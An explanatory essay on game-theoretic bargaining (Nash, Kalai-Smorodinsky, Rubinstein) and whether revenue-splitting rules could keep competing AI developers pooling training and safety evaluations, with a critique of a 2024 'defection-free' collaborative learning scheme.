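# Can the Nash bargaining solution keep rival AI developers sharing safety-relevant models?

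## The question and the Nash bargaining solution

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule from game theory for dividing a gain that two parties can make only together. John Nash (1950) derived it in *The Bargaining Problem* from a few conditions that a reasonable division should meet, and economists have since used it in models of wages and of dealings between firms. Companies that train rival AI models could make those models safer, and perhaps more valuable, by sharing some of their work. The Nash solution might persuade them to share by giving them a good rule for splitting the proceeds.

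Two developers might sell general-purpose AI models to the same customers, one with more computing power and a larger business, the other with data and safety tests that its rival lacks. If they pooled what they have, they would together earn more than they do apart. But each might do better still by taking what the other shares and withholding its own part, because its model would improve and its competitor's would not. This is defection, which includes both leaving a sharing deal and staying in it while secretly withholding.

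Developers can defect in different ways depending on what they share. In pooled training, several organizations improve models using their combined data, the updates they compute on that data, or the models themselves. They contribute for months, and a firm can quietly send its worst material. A checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters at some stage of training, is handed over once, and the recipient can keep using it long after the partnership ends. A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves dangerously or will help someone do harm. Developers might share the tests themselves, run them on each other's models, or report the results. Sharing evaluations gives a competitor less to sell than pooled training or sharing checkpoints does, though a developer can still leave out embarrassing results.

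As of December 2026, no frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) are publicly known to have agreed to split revenue in return for sharing safety-relevant models. Any judgment about whether such a deal would last must therefore rely on formal models, the experience of older industries that divided joint gains, and the law on agreements between competitors. Applying any of these requires a clear idea of how the developers would split the revenue.

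### The bargaining problem and Nash's four axioms

A bargaining problem consists of a set S of payoff pairs (u₁, u₂) that the parties could reach by agreement, and a disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), the payoffs they get if they make no deal. Nash assumes that S is closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that the straight line between any two points of S stays inside S. Convexity is a mild assumption, because two parties who could agree on either of two deals could also agree to toss a coin between them. He also assumes that some deal in S would leave both parties better off than d, since otherwise they would have no reason to bargain.

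The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a party's preferences, including those among gambles. Nash idealizes the parties as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Full information is a strong assumption for two secretive companies.

A solution is a rule f that picks one point f(S, d) for every bargaining problem. Nash's axioms, in modern notation, are these:

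1. Efficiency: the parties never settle on a deal if another would make both of them better off. If S contains v with v₁ > u₁ and v₂ > u₂, then f(S, d) ≠ u.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties get the same. If d₁ = d₂, and S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d).
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: striking out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves their choice alone. If S ⊆ T and f(T, d) lies in S, then f(S, d) = f(T, d).
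4. Invariance to rescaling: the units in which someone happens to write down utilities make no difference. If a new problem (S′, d′) replaces every uᵢ by cᵢuᵢ + kᵢ, with cᵢ > 0, then fᵢ(S′, d′) = cᵢfᵢ(S, d) + kᵢ.

The rescaling axiom is the least familiar. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so a party's preferences are the same whether its utilities run from 0 to 1 or from 50 to 90. A rule that obeys the axiom therefore can't depend on a deal being worth "more" to one party than to the other. Nash did not list this condition among his assumptions, because he had already built it into his account of utility. Modern treatments also tend to add individual rationality, f(S, d) ≥ d, which means that no party accepts less than its disagreement payoff. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, point out that this condition was considered too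 obvious to discuss in the classic papers.

Nash's theorem is that exactly one rule satisfies the four axioms. It picks the point of S, among those with u₁ ≥ d₁ and u₂ ≥ d₂, that maximizes the product of the two gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

### Why no other rule will do

The proof begins with the point in S that maximizes the product. Such a point exists because S is closed and bounded. It is unique because S is convex. If two different points tied for the largest product, the point halfway between them would also lie in S and have a larger product.

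We can rescale each party's utility by measuring it from the disagreement payoff, in units that make the party's gain at the maximizing point equal 1. The disagreement point becomes (0, 0) and the maximizing point becomes (1, 1), where the product is 1. Rescaling multiplies every product by the same constant, so the same point still maximizes the product. By the fourth axiom, solving the rescaled problem also solves the original one.

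In the rescaled problem, all of S lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Suppose it did not, and S held some point (a, b) with a + b > 2. Walk from (1, 1) a small fraction t of the way towards (a, b). By convexity every step of the walk stays in S. The product there is

1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1)

and for small enough t the middle term, which is positive, outweighs the last one. So the product exceeds 1 at a point of S, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the point where it is largest.

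Since S is bounded and lies under that line, it fits inside a large square T that has one side along the line and is symmetric about the diagonal u₁ = u₂. By symmetry, the solution to the bargaining problem on T lies on the diagonal. By efficiency, it also lies on the line, so it must be (1, 1), where the two meet.

S lies inside T and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives, the parties must choose (1, 1) from S as well. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into the point that maximizes the product in the original problem, so any rule that obeys the axioms must choose that point.

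The product rule also obeys these conditions. A deal that is better for both parties has a larger product, so the rule is efficient. In a symmetric problem, swapping the parties' gains leaves the product unchanged, and since only one point has the largest product, it must give both parties equal gains. A point with the largest product in T also has the largest product in any part of T that contains it. Rescaling multiplies every product by the same factor, so it doesn't change which point is best.

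Independence lets the proof take the solution for S from a symmetric set that includes many deals nobody can actually make. This is surprising because S may be very lopsided, offering one party far more than the other.

### Dividing a gain of 6

In the example of the two developers, let the first firm earn 10 alone and the second earn 4. If they share, they can earn 20 together. We assume that they can pass money between them and that each cares only about how much it ends up with. The surplus, meaning what the parties gain together beyond what they would have without a deal, is 20 − 14 = 6.

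If the first firm takes g of the surplus, the second gets 6 − g, and the product of their gains is g(6 − g). The product is 5 at g = 1, 8 at g = 2, and reaches its maximum of 9 at g = 3. Each firm then gains 3, and they finish with 13 and 7.

The rule divides the surplus equally and leaves the unequal starting positions unchanged. Splitting the whole 20 equally would give the first firm 10, the same as it could earn without sharing anything, so the product of the two firms' gains would be zero.

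Sharing alone will rarely produce 13 and 7. Suppose the pooled work mostly helps the smaller firm, so that before any payment the first firm earns 11 and the second earns 9. The second firm then owes the first a side payment of 2, meaning money transferred as part of the deal. Nash treats this case at the end of his paper. When money is available and an extra unit of it is worth about the same to each side, the parties should pick the plan with the largest total and then use money to even out the gains.

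Without money, the answer can be quite different. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter goods. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. Comparing the two gains is meaningless because the utility scales are arbitrary. Developers who swapped checkpoints for test results without cash would be in the same position as Bill and Jack.

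With money, a simple formula covers every case. If the firms can earn V together, the first gets

(V + d₁ − d₂) / 2

and the second gets the rest. The table applies it to the two developers, holding the joint total at 20, and also shows what happens when the firms carry unequal weight in the bargain.

| Situation | Surplus | First firm gets | Second firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone they earn 10 and 4 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
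| The second firm could earn 6 alone | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| The first firm could earn 12 alone | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| The second firm could earn only 2 alone | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 10 and 4 alone, two-thirds of the weight on the first firm | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| 10 and 4 alone, two-thirds of the weight on the second firm | 6 | 12 | 8 |

The weights come from dropping the symmetry axiom. The rule then maximizes (u₁ − d₁)^α (u₂ − d₂)^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and measures the first party's bargaining power. If the parties can transfer money, the first party takes the fraction α of the surplus. Attitudes to risk can have the same effect without any change in the weights. If the second firm is short of cash and dreads losing the deal, its utility might be the square root of its gain. The ordinary Nash rule then maximizes g√(6 − g), where g is the first firm's gain. The maximum is at g = 4, which gives a split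 of 14 and 6.

The table shows that the first firm gets 14 whether it raises its own stand-alone earnings by 2 or cuts the second firm's by 2. Each firm therefore has a reason to hurt the other before talks begin, which could make cooperation harder. Nash excluded this in 1950 by assuming that neither party could affect the other's welfare without its consent. Competing developers can do so through prices, release dates and hiring, so the stand-alone earnings of 10 and 4 already result from competition between the firms.

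Nash returned to the problem in 1953 and proposed a game that *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the field, describes. Each party first binds itself to what it will do if the talks fail. Those threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement. But the result depends on the threats being binding. A developer that threatened to sell below cost until its rival signed would have to be locked into that policy if the rival refused, and companies can rarely bind themselves so firmly.

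### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

The best-known rival to Nash's rule came from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, who kept most of his axioms but replaced independence with another. To see their objection to Nash's rule, suppose a financing condition prevents the second developer from gaining more than 3 from the deal, while the first can still gain up to 6. Under Nash's rule this cap changes nothing, because the deal the developers would have chosen without it, a gain of 3 each, is still available. Yet the first developer could fairly object that it gets only half of its maximum possible gain while the second gets all of its own.

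On Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, each party gets the same fraction of its best possible gain. Write m₁ and m₂ for the highest payoffs the parties could reach in any deal that leaves neither worse off than d. The solution is the efficient point where

(u₁ − d₁) / (u₂ − d₂) = (m₁ − d₁) / (m₂ − d₂)

With the cap, the firms could gain at most 6 and 3, so they gain 4 and 2 and finish with 14 and 6. Without the cap, each firm could gain as much as 6, so the ratio is one to one and the rule gives 13 and 7, as Nash's does.

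Monotonicity replaces the independence axiom. Roughly, if one party's possibilities improve at every level of the other's payoff, while the other's best payoff stays the same, the favored party should not get less. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose no money can change hands, and the available gains lie on or below the lines from (0, 4) to (3, 3) to (4, 0). The Nash solution is (3, 3). Now a new arrangement pushes the frontier out to the line from (0, 4) to (4, 2.8). For any given gain to the first firm, the second can now gain at least as much as before, and usually more. But the product of the gains is now largest at (4, 2.8), so Nash's rule reduces the second firm's gain from 3 to 2.8 even though its opportunities improved. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives both firms about 3.08.

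This objection seems fair if the rule is supposed to describe what a just arbitrator would impose. It matters less if the rule is supposed to predict how self-interested parties would settle, and it hardly matters for two developers who can pay each other freely, because then the two rules agree. The rules give different results when something limits the payments, as competition law or a shortage of cash might.

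### From axioms to haggling

The axioms describe the outcome bargaining should reach, but not the process of reaching it. Someone who accepts the theorem can therefore still doubt that two hard-headed firms trading offers and counter-offers would reach the point that maximizes the product of their gains. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein answered much of this doubt with a model that the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues sets out in full.

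Two players have a surplus of size 1 to divide. The first proposes a division, and the second either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later. They alternate in this way until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each player values a payoff less the later it comes. Its discount factor, δ₁ or δ₂, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the value of next period's payoff relative to the same payoff now. Rubinstein looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came.

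Let x be the share that the first player asks for itself when it proposes, and y the share that the second asks for itself when its turn comes. A proposer need offer the other only what waiting would be worth, so

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

and solving the pair gives x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂). Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium and that the players agree at once. A neat later proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton takes the highest and lowest payoffs that any equilibrium could give a player, and shows that both must satisfy these same two equations, so that they coincide.

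With equal discount factors, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus, which is 6 for the two developers. At δ = 0.9, the firm that proposes first gains 3.16 and the other gains 2.84. If they can exchange offers faster, less value is lost between offers and δ rises. At δ = 0.99, the gains are 3.02 and 2.98. As δ approaches 1, the gains approach 3 each, and the firms' earnings approach 13 and 7.

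Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) generalized the connection in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* by studying two versions of the game. In one, the parties agree because they are impatient. In the other, they don't mind waiting but fear that the talks will collapse. Each version has a single perfect equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible.

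The version in which talks can collapse shows why. If every refusal has a probability p of ending the talks for good, whoever responds to an offer gains 1 − p times what it would gain as proposer. The divisions that the two parties would propose therefore have the same product of gains. At p = 0.1, the developers' proposals are (3.16, 2.84) and (2.84, 3.16), and both have a product of about 8.98. As p shrinks, the proposals move along the frontier towards (3, 3), the point between them with the largest product.

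The haggling models also explain where bargaining power might come from. The 1989 survey shows that when impatience is the main pressure to agree, each side's weight is inversely proportional to its discount rate, the rate at which it marks down future money. If the second developer's discount rate is twice the first's, perhaps because it is running out of funding, the first takes two-thirds of the surplus, and the split is 14 and 6. When the main pressure is instead the fear that talks will collapse, and patience hardly matters, the weights are equal again.

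The models also show where to put the disagreement point, which matters more for applications. According to the survey, the disagreement point should reflect what the parties earn while talks continue. What a party could earn only by leaving for good is an outside option, and it affects the split only if it beats what the party would have got by staying.

This distinction can change the split substantially. If the developers go on selling their existing models during the talks, then 10 and 4 are what they earn in the meantime, and the split is 13 and 7. If both instead froze their products until they settled, and could get the 10 and the 4 only by breaking off the talks, they would bargain over the whole 20 from a starting point of zero and get 10 each. The first firm could do no better by leaving, so its threat to leave would not be credible. Since real developers keep selling while they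 negotiate, 13 and 7 looks like the better prediction for them. An analyst who started from what each firm could get elsewhere might also reach 13 and 7, but only because those figures happen to equal the earnings during the talks in this example.

The uniqueness result is hard to apply to the AI industry for two reasons. First, it holds for two players. The survey gives an example, due to Shaked, in which three players take turns proposing a division, and as long as the discount factor is at least one half, an equilibrium exists for every possible division. As far as this theory goes, a deal among three or four frontier developers could therefore end up almost anywhere. Second, Rubinstein's players do nothing to each other while they wait, whereas AI developers compete while they negotiate. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* studies bargainers whose payoffs during a disagreement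 come from a game they play against each other. When these bargainers are patient, there can be many equilibria, some with long and wasteful delay, even though everyone is rational and fully informed. Some of these games still have one equilibrium with immediate agreement, but developers cannot count on being in one of them.

### What people do in the laboratory

Navarro and Veszteg tested the axioms with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all of them students. Each participant owned a virtual chicken farm. Randomly matched pairs had five minutes to divide 150 hens. They could send proposals and chat freely, and they earned one euro cent or one yen per egg. Across rounds, the experimenters varied how many eggs a hen laid on each farm, how many hens each farm would have if the pair failed to agree, and whether a farm paid tax on high earnings.

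About 86% of pairs reached agreement, and 99% of the agreements distributed every hen. When the two farms were identical, 86% of pairs in Paris and 93% in Tokyo split the hens equally. The results also supported monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, though the latter has attracted much criticism.

Rescaling the payoffs changed the bargain. When one farm's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both predicted that the hens would still be split 75 and 75, because doubling the eggs only changes the units. The most common bargain instead gave 50 hens to the productive farm and 100 to the other, so that each player got the same money. Both rules predicted poorly across the experiment as a whole. The rule closest to the data was deal-me-out, which splits the money equally unless that would leave someone below their disagreement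 payoff. In that case, that person gets their disagreement payoff and the other takes the rest.

One round resembles the two developers' situation. The farms' hens were equally productive, but without a deal one farm would have 90 and the other 30. Nash's rule gives them 105 and 45. About a fifth of the agreements that pairs reached left one farm with less than it would have had by refusing. In two other lopsided rounds, more than half of agreements did so. Many people were willing to give up individual rationality, the condition that no party accepts less than it would have without a deal, for the sake of equality. Among the pairs that failed to agree, 64% failed because the weaker party would not take less than its partner, even when it was offered more than it would have without a deal.

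Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found a milder form of the same effect. Their subjects responded about half as much as the theory predicts to changes in disagreement payoffs, whether their own or their opponent's. Risk aversion could not explain this, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could.

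If these results carried over to the developers, the split would move towards equality. Deal-me-out gives them 10 and 10. If they responded to their stand-alone earnings half as strongly as Nash's rule requires, they would settle at 11.5 and 8.5. It's doubtful that companies would go so far. A student might give up a few cents to be fair to a stranger, but a board that signed away more than it gained would have to answer to shareholders. The students could also aim for an equal split because they saw each other's payoffs, which rival developers mostly can't. The more believable danger is that the smaller firm's managers may refuse 7 when the larger firm gets 13, even though 7 is well above the 4 their firm would earn alone.

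### A deal that the parties keep

This theory and the experiments all concern how parties reach a deal. In Rubinstein's game, an accepted offer takes effect immediately and the game ends. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, let their subjects chat and make proposals freely, then treated any agreement as binding. That simplification is sensible for dividing a sum of money, because the parties have nothing left to do after they agree.

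Pooling between AI developers is different because most of the exchange happens after the agreement is made. One firm might send a checkpoint in March and expect test results in June, but the other will have the checkpoint whether or not it sends the results. If a court can tell when someone has broken the contract and will enforce it, the problem may be manageable. Otherwise the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest, which depends on what each would lose later by cheating now. The product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) doesn't include the payoff from taking without giving.

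## Two firms selling competing models: the defection-free training scheme of 2024

Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, tried to design pooled training that competitors would have no reason to leave. They considered two firms that sell to the same customers, so each can lose money by helping the other, as AI developers can. In their procedure neither firm ever loses revenue by taking part, and they proved that under a certain condition it ends at the Nash bargaining solution. Of the published theorems, this one probably comes closest to supporting the hope that Nash's rule could keep rival developers sharing.

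### How the two firms earn money

Each firm sells one model. The model's quality, a number between 0 and 1, is 1 minus its average loss (a measure of its errors) over both firms' data. The stronger firm's model has quality s, and the weaker firm's has quality w.

Customers all agree on which model is better but differ in how much they value quality. A customer's type θ measures this value, and types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A customer of type θ gets θs − P from buying the stronger model at price P, θw − p from buying the weaker one at price p, and 0 from buying nothing.

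The customer who is indifferent between the weaker model and nothing has θ = p/w. The customer who is indifferent between the two models has θ = (P − p)/(s − w). Anyone who values quality more than that buys the stronger model, people between the two marks buy the weaker one, and the rest go without. Sales are therefore

stronger firm: 1 − (P − p)/(s − w)

weaker firm: (P − p)/(s − w) − p/w

Each firm picks the price that brings it the most revenue given the other's price. For the weaker firm that is p = wP/(2s), and for the stronger firm it is P = (p + s − w)/2. Solving the pair gives

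P = 2s(s − w)/(4s − w) and p = w(s − w)/(4s − w)

and multiplying prices by sales gives the revenues:

stronger firm: 4s²(s − w)/(4s − w)²

weaker firm: sw(s − w)/(4s − w)²

The model includes no costs, so revenue equals profit. It therefore omits the computing bill, which is enormous for a frontier developer.

Both prices contain the factor s − w, so the firms can charge more when their models are further apart. When the stronger model improves, both firms earn more, because the wider gap also benefits the weaker firm. When the weaker model improves, the stronger firm always earns less. The weaker firm's revenue rises until w reaches 4/7 of s and then falls, because tougher price competition costs it more than the better model brings in.

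Economists knew most of this long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, studied how a gap in quality softens price competition. Choi and Shin (1992), in *A Comment on a Model of Vertical Product Differentiation*, showed that if some customers buy nothing, the lower-quality firm chooses 4/7 of its rival's quality and charges 2/7 of its rival's price.

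### Sharing everything, and sharing one way

Werner and colleagues consider two makers of self-driving cars, one with mostly urban data and the other with mostly rural data. Each could build a better car with the other's help. The firms use federated learning, a form of pooled training in which they share model updates but not raw data. One firm helps the other by running the other's model on its own data and sending back the loss, or the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce errors.

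If both firms share without limit, their models become equally good, and as good as they can be. Customers then have no reason to pay more for one than the other, so the firms undercut each other until both prices reach zero and neither earns anything. This collapse depends on price competition. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) showed in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* that full sharing gives the largest joint profit when firms compete on quality and not on price.

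One-way sharing has very different results depending on which firm shares. If only the stronger firm shares, the weaker firm learns from both sets of data while its rival learns from one. The weaker model can then overtake the stronger one, so the stronger firm has good reason to stop sharing. If only the weaker firm shares, both firms earn more, because the stronger model improves and the wider gap between the models lets both firms raise their prices.

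So the weaker firm does better by giving its work to a stronger competitor for nothing than by keeping it to itself. Its customers pay more for the same model because the better alternative has become more expensive. But its model never improves, and Werner and colleagues wanted a fairer arrangement in which both firms learn.

### Capping the weaker firm's improvement

The scheme's disagreement point is the firms' revenues before any sharing, which assumes that if either firm leaves, both keep the models they have. The Nash point is the pair of model qualities that maximizes the product of the two firms' gains in revenue. It always puts the stronger model at the best attainable quality, since improving that model helps both firms. The firms therefore bargain over how good the weaker model should become.

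The training runs in rounds:

1. The stronger firm improves its model using gradients from both firms' data.
2. The weaker firm checks whether its model is still below its quality at the Nash point, and whether the ratio w/s is no higher than it would be there. If either check fails, the weaker firm waits.
3. If both checks pass, the firms calculate a cap, the highest quality the weaker model could have without pushing the stronger firm's revenue below what it was in the previous round.
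4. The weaker firm improves its model, with the stronger firm's help, but not past the cap.

Suppose the models have qualities of 0.8 and 0.4, and the stronger one improves to 0.82 in a round. The cap on the weaker model's quality is then about 0.424. At that cap, the stronger firm would earn 0.131, the same as before the round, so the weaker firm would get the whole benefit of its rival's improvement.

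The stronger firm must not improve too fast. Each round's cap on the weaker firm's improvement depends only on the previous round, so the weaker firm can't save unused allowance for later. Once the stronger model can't improve further, any improvement in the weaker one would lower the stronger firm's revenue, so the cap allows none. For a weaker firm that starts far behind, the proof therefore limits the stronger model to improvements of about 3% a round.

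The convergence theorem's only condition on the starting point is that the weaker model's initial quality is no higher than its quality at the Nash point. If this holds, then for some step sizes the training converges to the Nash point without either firm losing revenue in any round. The remaining shortfall in the product of gains depends on how far the stronger model is from its best and how far the ratio w/s is from its target. If the weaker model starts above its Nash-point quality, the training cannot reach the Nash point, because the procedure never makes a model worse.

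In the June 2024 version of *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, Werner and colleagues called the exceptions trivial. In the abstract of the later version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they more carefully claimed convergence "for a large range of starting conditions".

The proof also assumes that the losses are convex, meaning roughly that a model which keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point without getting stuck in a local dip. The losses of modern neural networks are not convex. Several steps also rely on plots where one would expect algebra. More important for developers, the firms in the paper have already learned all they can from their own data. A frontier developer that left a sharing deal would go on improving alone, so it would lose less by leaving than these firms do. Both firms must also know the best attainable quality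 in advance to calculate the Nash point, which they check against in every round.

### A worked example

Suppose the models start at qualities of 0.8 and 0.4, and the two firms' combined data would allow a quality of 1.0. This example isn't in the paper, but all its figures come from the paper's formulas.

Before any sharing, the stronger firm charges 0.229 and sells to 57% of customers, while the weaker firm charges 0.057 and sells to 29%. At the Nash point, the stronger model has a quality of 1.0 and the weaker model has a quality of about 0.46, a little better than before. Revenue rises from 0.131 to 0.173 for the stronger firm and from 0.016 to 0.020 for the weaker firm.

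The ratio w/s starts at 0.5, above its target of 0.46, so the weaker firm helps its rival and gets no help in return until the stronger model's quality reaches about 0.875. The weaker firm's revenue still rises during this period, from 0.0163 to 0.0173. After that, the two models improve in proportion, and so do the revenues, because the revenue formulas scale with quality when the ratio is fixed.

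The table compares this with the other ways of sharing. Its last column gives the customers' net benefit, the total value they get from the models minus what they pay.

| Outcome | Stronger firm's model | Weaker firm's model | Stronger firm earns | Weaker firm earns | Together | Customers' net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.131 | 0.016 | 0.147 | 0.212 |
| Nash point | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.173 | 0.020 | 0.193 | 0.250 |
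| Only the weaker firm shares | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.185 | 0.019 | 0.204 | 0.231 |
| Only the stronger firm shares, and its rival overtakes it | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.078 | 0.094 | 0.391 |
| Both share everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| The weaker firm shares, then leaves the market | 1.0 | none | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

Customers do best when the firms do worst. The Nash point leaves customers better off than no sharing, but gives them only half of what they would get if both firms shared everything.

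Werner and colleagues say the Nash point maximizes the firms' joint surplus. This is wrong in the ordinary sense of "joint surplus", since Nash's rule maximizes the product of the firms' gains, not their sum. The firms would earn more in total if only the weaker one shared.

### The test on handwritten digits

Werner and colleagues tried the scheme on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s. Each firm had 1,000 training images. About 80% of the weaker firm's images showed digits from 0 to 5, compared with 20% of the stronger firm's, so neither firm could learn the whole task well alone. The stronger firm got a head start of ten passes through its data. The test images covered all the digits.

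When both firms shared everything, their models converged to the same quality and their revenues went to zero. When only the stronger firm shared, the weaker model overtook it. Under the capped scheme, both models improved, neither firm's revenue fell, and the product of gains approached its maximum. It's encouraging that the scheme worked even though LeNet-5, as a neural network, has non-convex losses.

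The experiment tests only the training, because no customers took part and the revenues were calculated by applying the formulas to the measured qualities. The paper also reports that the stronger firm's revenue became negative when it alone shared, which can't happen to a firm that has no costs and never sets a price below zero. The stronger firm's formula gives a negative number if it is still used after the other firm's model becomes better, which is probably what happened.

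The paper also reports that both firms earned more under the capped scheme than when only the weaker firm shared. This contradicts the formulas for the stronger firm, which earns 0.185 with one-way sharing and 0.173 at the Nash point in the example above. Helping its rival can't raise the stronger firm's revenue unless its own model also ends up better, so the difference presumably comes from how the models were trained in the two runs.

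### Developers whose models are nearly equal

Once the weaker model's quality passes 4/7 of the stronger one's, improving it further costs both firms money. The Nash point therefore never puts the weaker model above 4/7 of the best attainable quality, or about 0.57 if the best is 1.0. This means a weaker firm that starts above that mark is always outside Werner and colleagues' convergence theorem, though they don't draw this conclusion. The limit is often lower. For example, if the stronger firm is at 0.8, the theorem's condition fails for a weaker firm above about 0.48.

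Two firms with models of quality 0.8 and 0.7 compete so fiercely that their revenues are only 0.041 and 0.009. The Nash point would put the weaker model at about 0.46, well below its current level. The training procedure can't make a model worse, so it leaves the weaker one at 0.7 while the stronger one climbs to 1.0. Both revenues more than double, to 0.110 and 0.019.

Nearly equal firms therefore have a lot to gain from a deal, but it would require one of them to give everything and stop improving, and they would have trouble agreeing on which. The firm at 0.7 would earn 0.078 instead of 0.019 if it received all the help and rose to 1.0 while its rival stayed at 0.8.

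The leading AI developers may be in this position. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, Google's best model 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best of the open-weights models, which anyone can download and run once they are released, but its developer had yet to release it. Four-sevenths of 58 is about 33, so all four models are well above the threshold if it applies to these scores. GPT-6 Astra would fall below it only if pooled training could lift the best score to about 100.

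The stronger firm also changes quickly in practice, whereas in the training scheme it is always the same one. By mid-November a newer Google model had scored 60 on the index, and OpenAI had overtaken it with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Real models fit the scale from 0 to 1 only loosely, though, because an index score of 0 means that a model fails every test, while a quality of 0 in the formulas means that nobody would pay for it. If Kimi's weights are released and customers can use it for almost nothing, developers can charge only for what they offer beyond its score of 46. Subtracting 46 from October's scores leaves 12 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI and 4 for Google. Anthropic and OpenAI are still nearly equal, but Google is now well below 4/7 of Anthropic's score.

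A single scale may also be the wrong way to compare models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on this index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An overall score is also an imperfect guide to what a model is worth to a customer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

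Equal quality need not drive prices to zero if customers disagree about which model is better. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on its then-current index, although a task cost $3.26 with one and $7.63 with the other. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that no model dominates across all uses and that price differences persist among models of similar measured intelligence, with open-source models 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones. *State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, and concluded that language models are not yet a commodity. Demirer and colleagues also used OpenRouter's data, so the two studies are not fully independent.

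These findings count against the extreme prediction that both firms' revenues would vanish if they shared everything. But helping a rival would still cost a leading developer money, though less than the formulas imply, because customers who prefer its model for some tasks could switch when the rival's gets better.

### Taking without giving

In Werner and colleagues' model, a firm leaves the scheme only if its revenue falls. "Defection-free" means that no firm's revenue falls from one round to the next. This is a much weaker guarantee than the name suggests, because a firm could still earn more by cheating. At the Nash point the stronger firm earns 0.173, but it would earn 0.185, about 7% more, if it took everything the weaker firm offered and gave nothing back.

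The weaker firm can't easily punish this. Suppose that when the stronger model has reached 0.9, the weaker firm realizes it will get no help. It earns 0.0176 if it stops sharing and 0.0185 if it keeps sharing and gets nothing back, so it earns more by continuing. Stopping would cost it less than 0.001 but would cost its rival 0.027, by holding the rival's revenue at 0.158 instead of 0.185. A firm that expected to deal with the same rival again might well accept that loss, but the paper's model gives it no reason to, because each firm considers only its revenue from one round to the next.

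The weaker firm also has an incentive to defect. To calculate the cap, it needs a copy of the stronger firm's model so that it can measure how well the model does on the weaker firm's data. It would gain nothing by selling that copy, because two identical models both sell for nothing. But if it used the model to reach 1.0 while its rival remained at 0.8, it would earn 0.078, almost four times its revenue at the Nash point.

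If training were gradual, the stronger firm would see its revenue falling and stop helping long before that happened. It would not have this protection if it handed over a checkpoint all at once.

Werner and colleagues rule out all of this by assuming that the firms are "trusted parties" who exchange information honestly. They allow the exchange to run through a trusted central coordinator, which could keep each firm from seeing the other's model. But a coordinator can't tell from an update alone whether the data behind it are good. Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues pointed out in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) that competitors can have reason to send updates that damage each other's models.

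### Paying with money instead of quality

At the Nash point, the stronger firm gains about 12 times as much as the weaker one, 0.042 against 0.0034. In the example of two developers with a surplus of 6, the developers could pay each other, and each gained 3. Here the stronger firm can reward its partner only by improving the partner's model, which at the Nash point costs it about 12 units of revenue for every unit the partner gains. The Nash solution is the point where the ratio of the two firms' gains equals this rate of exchange.

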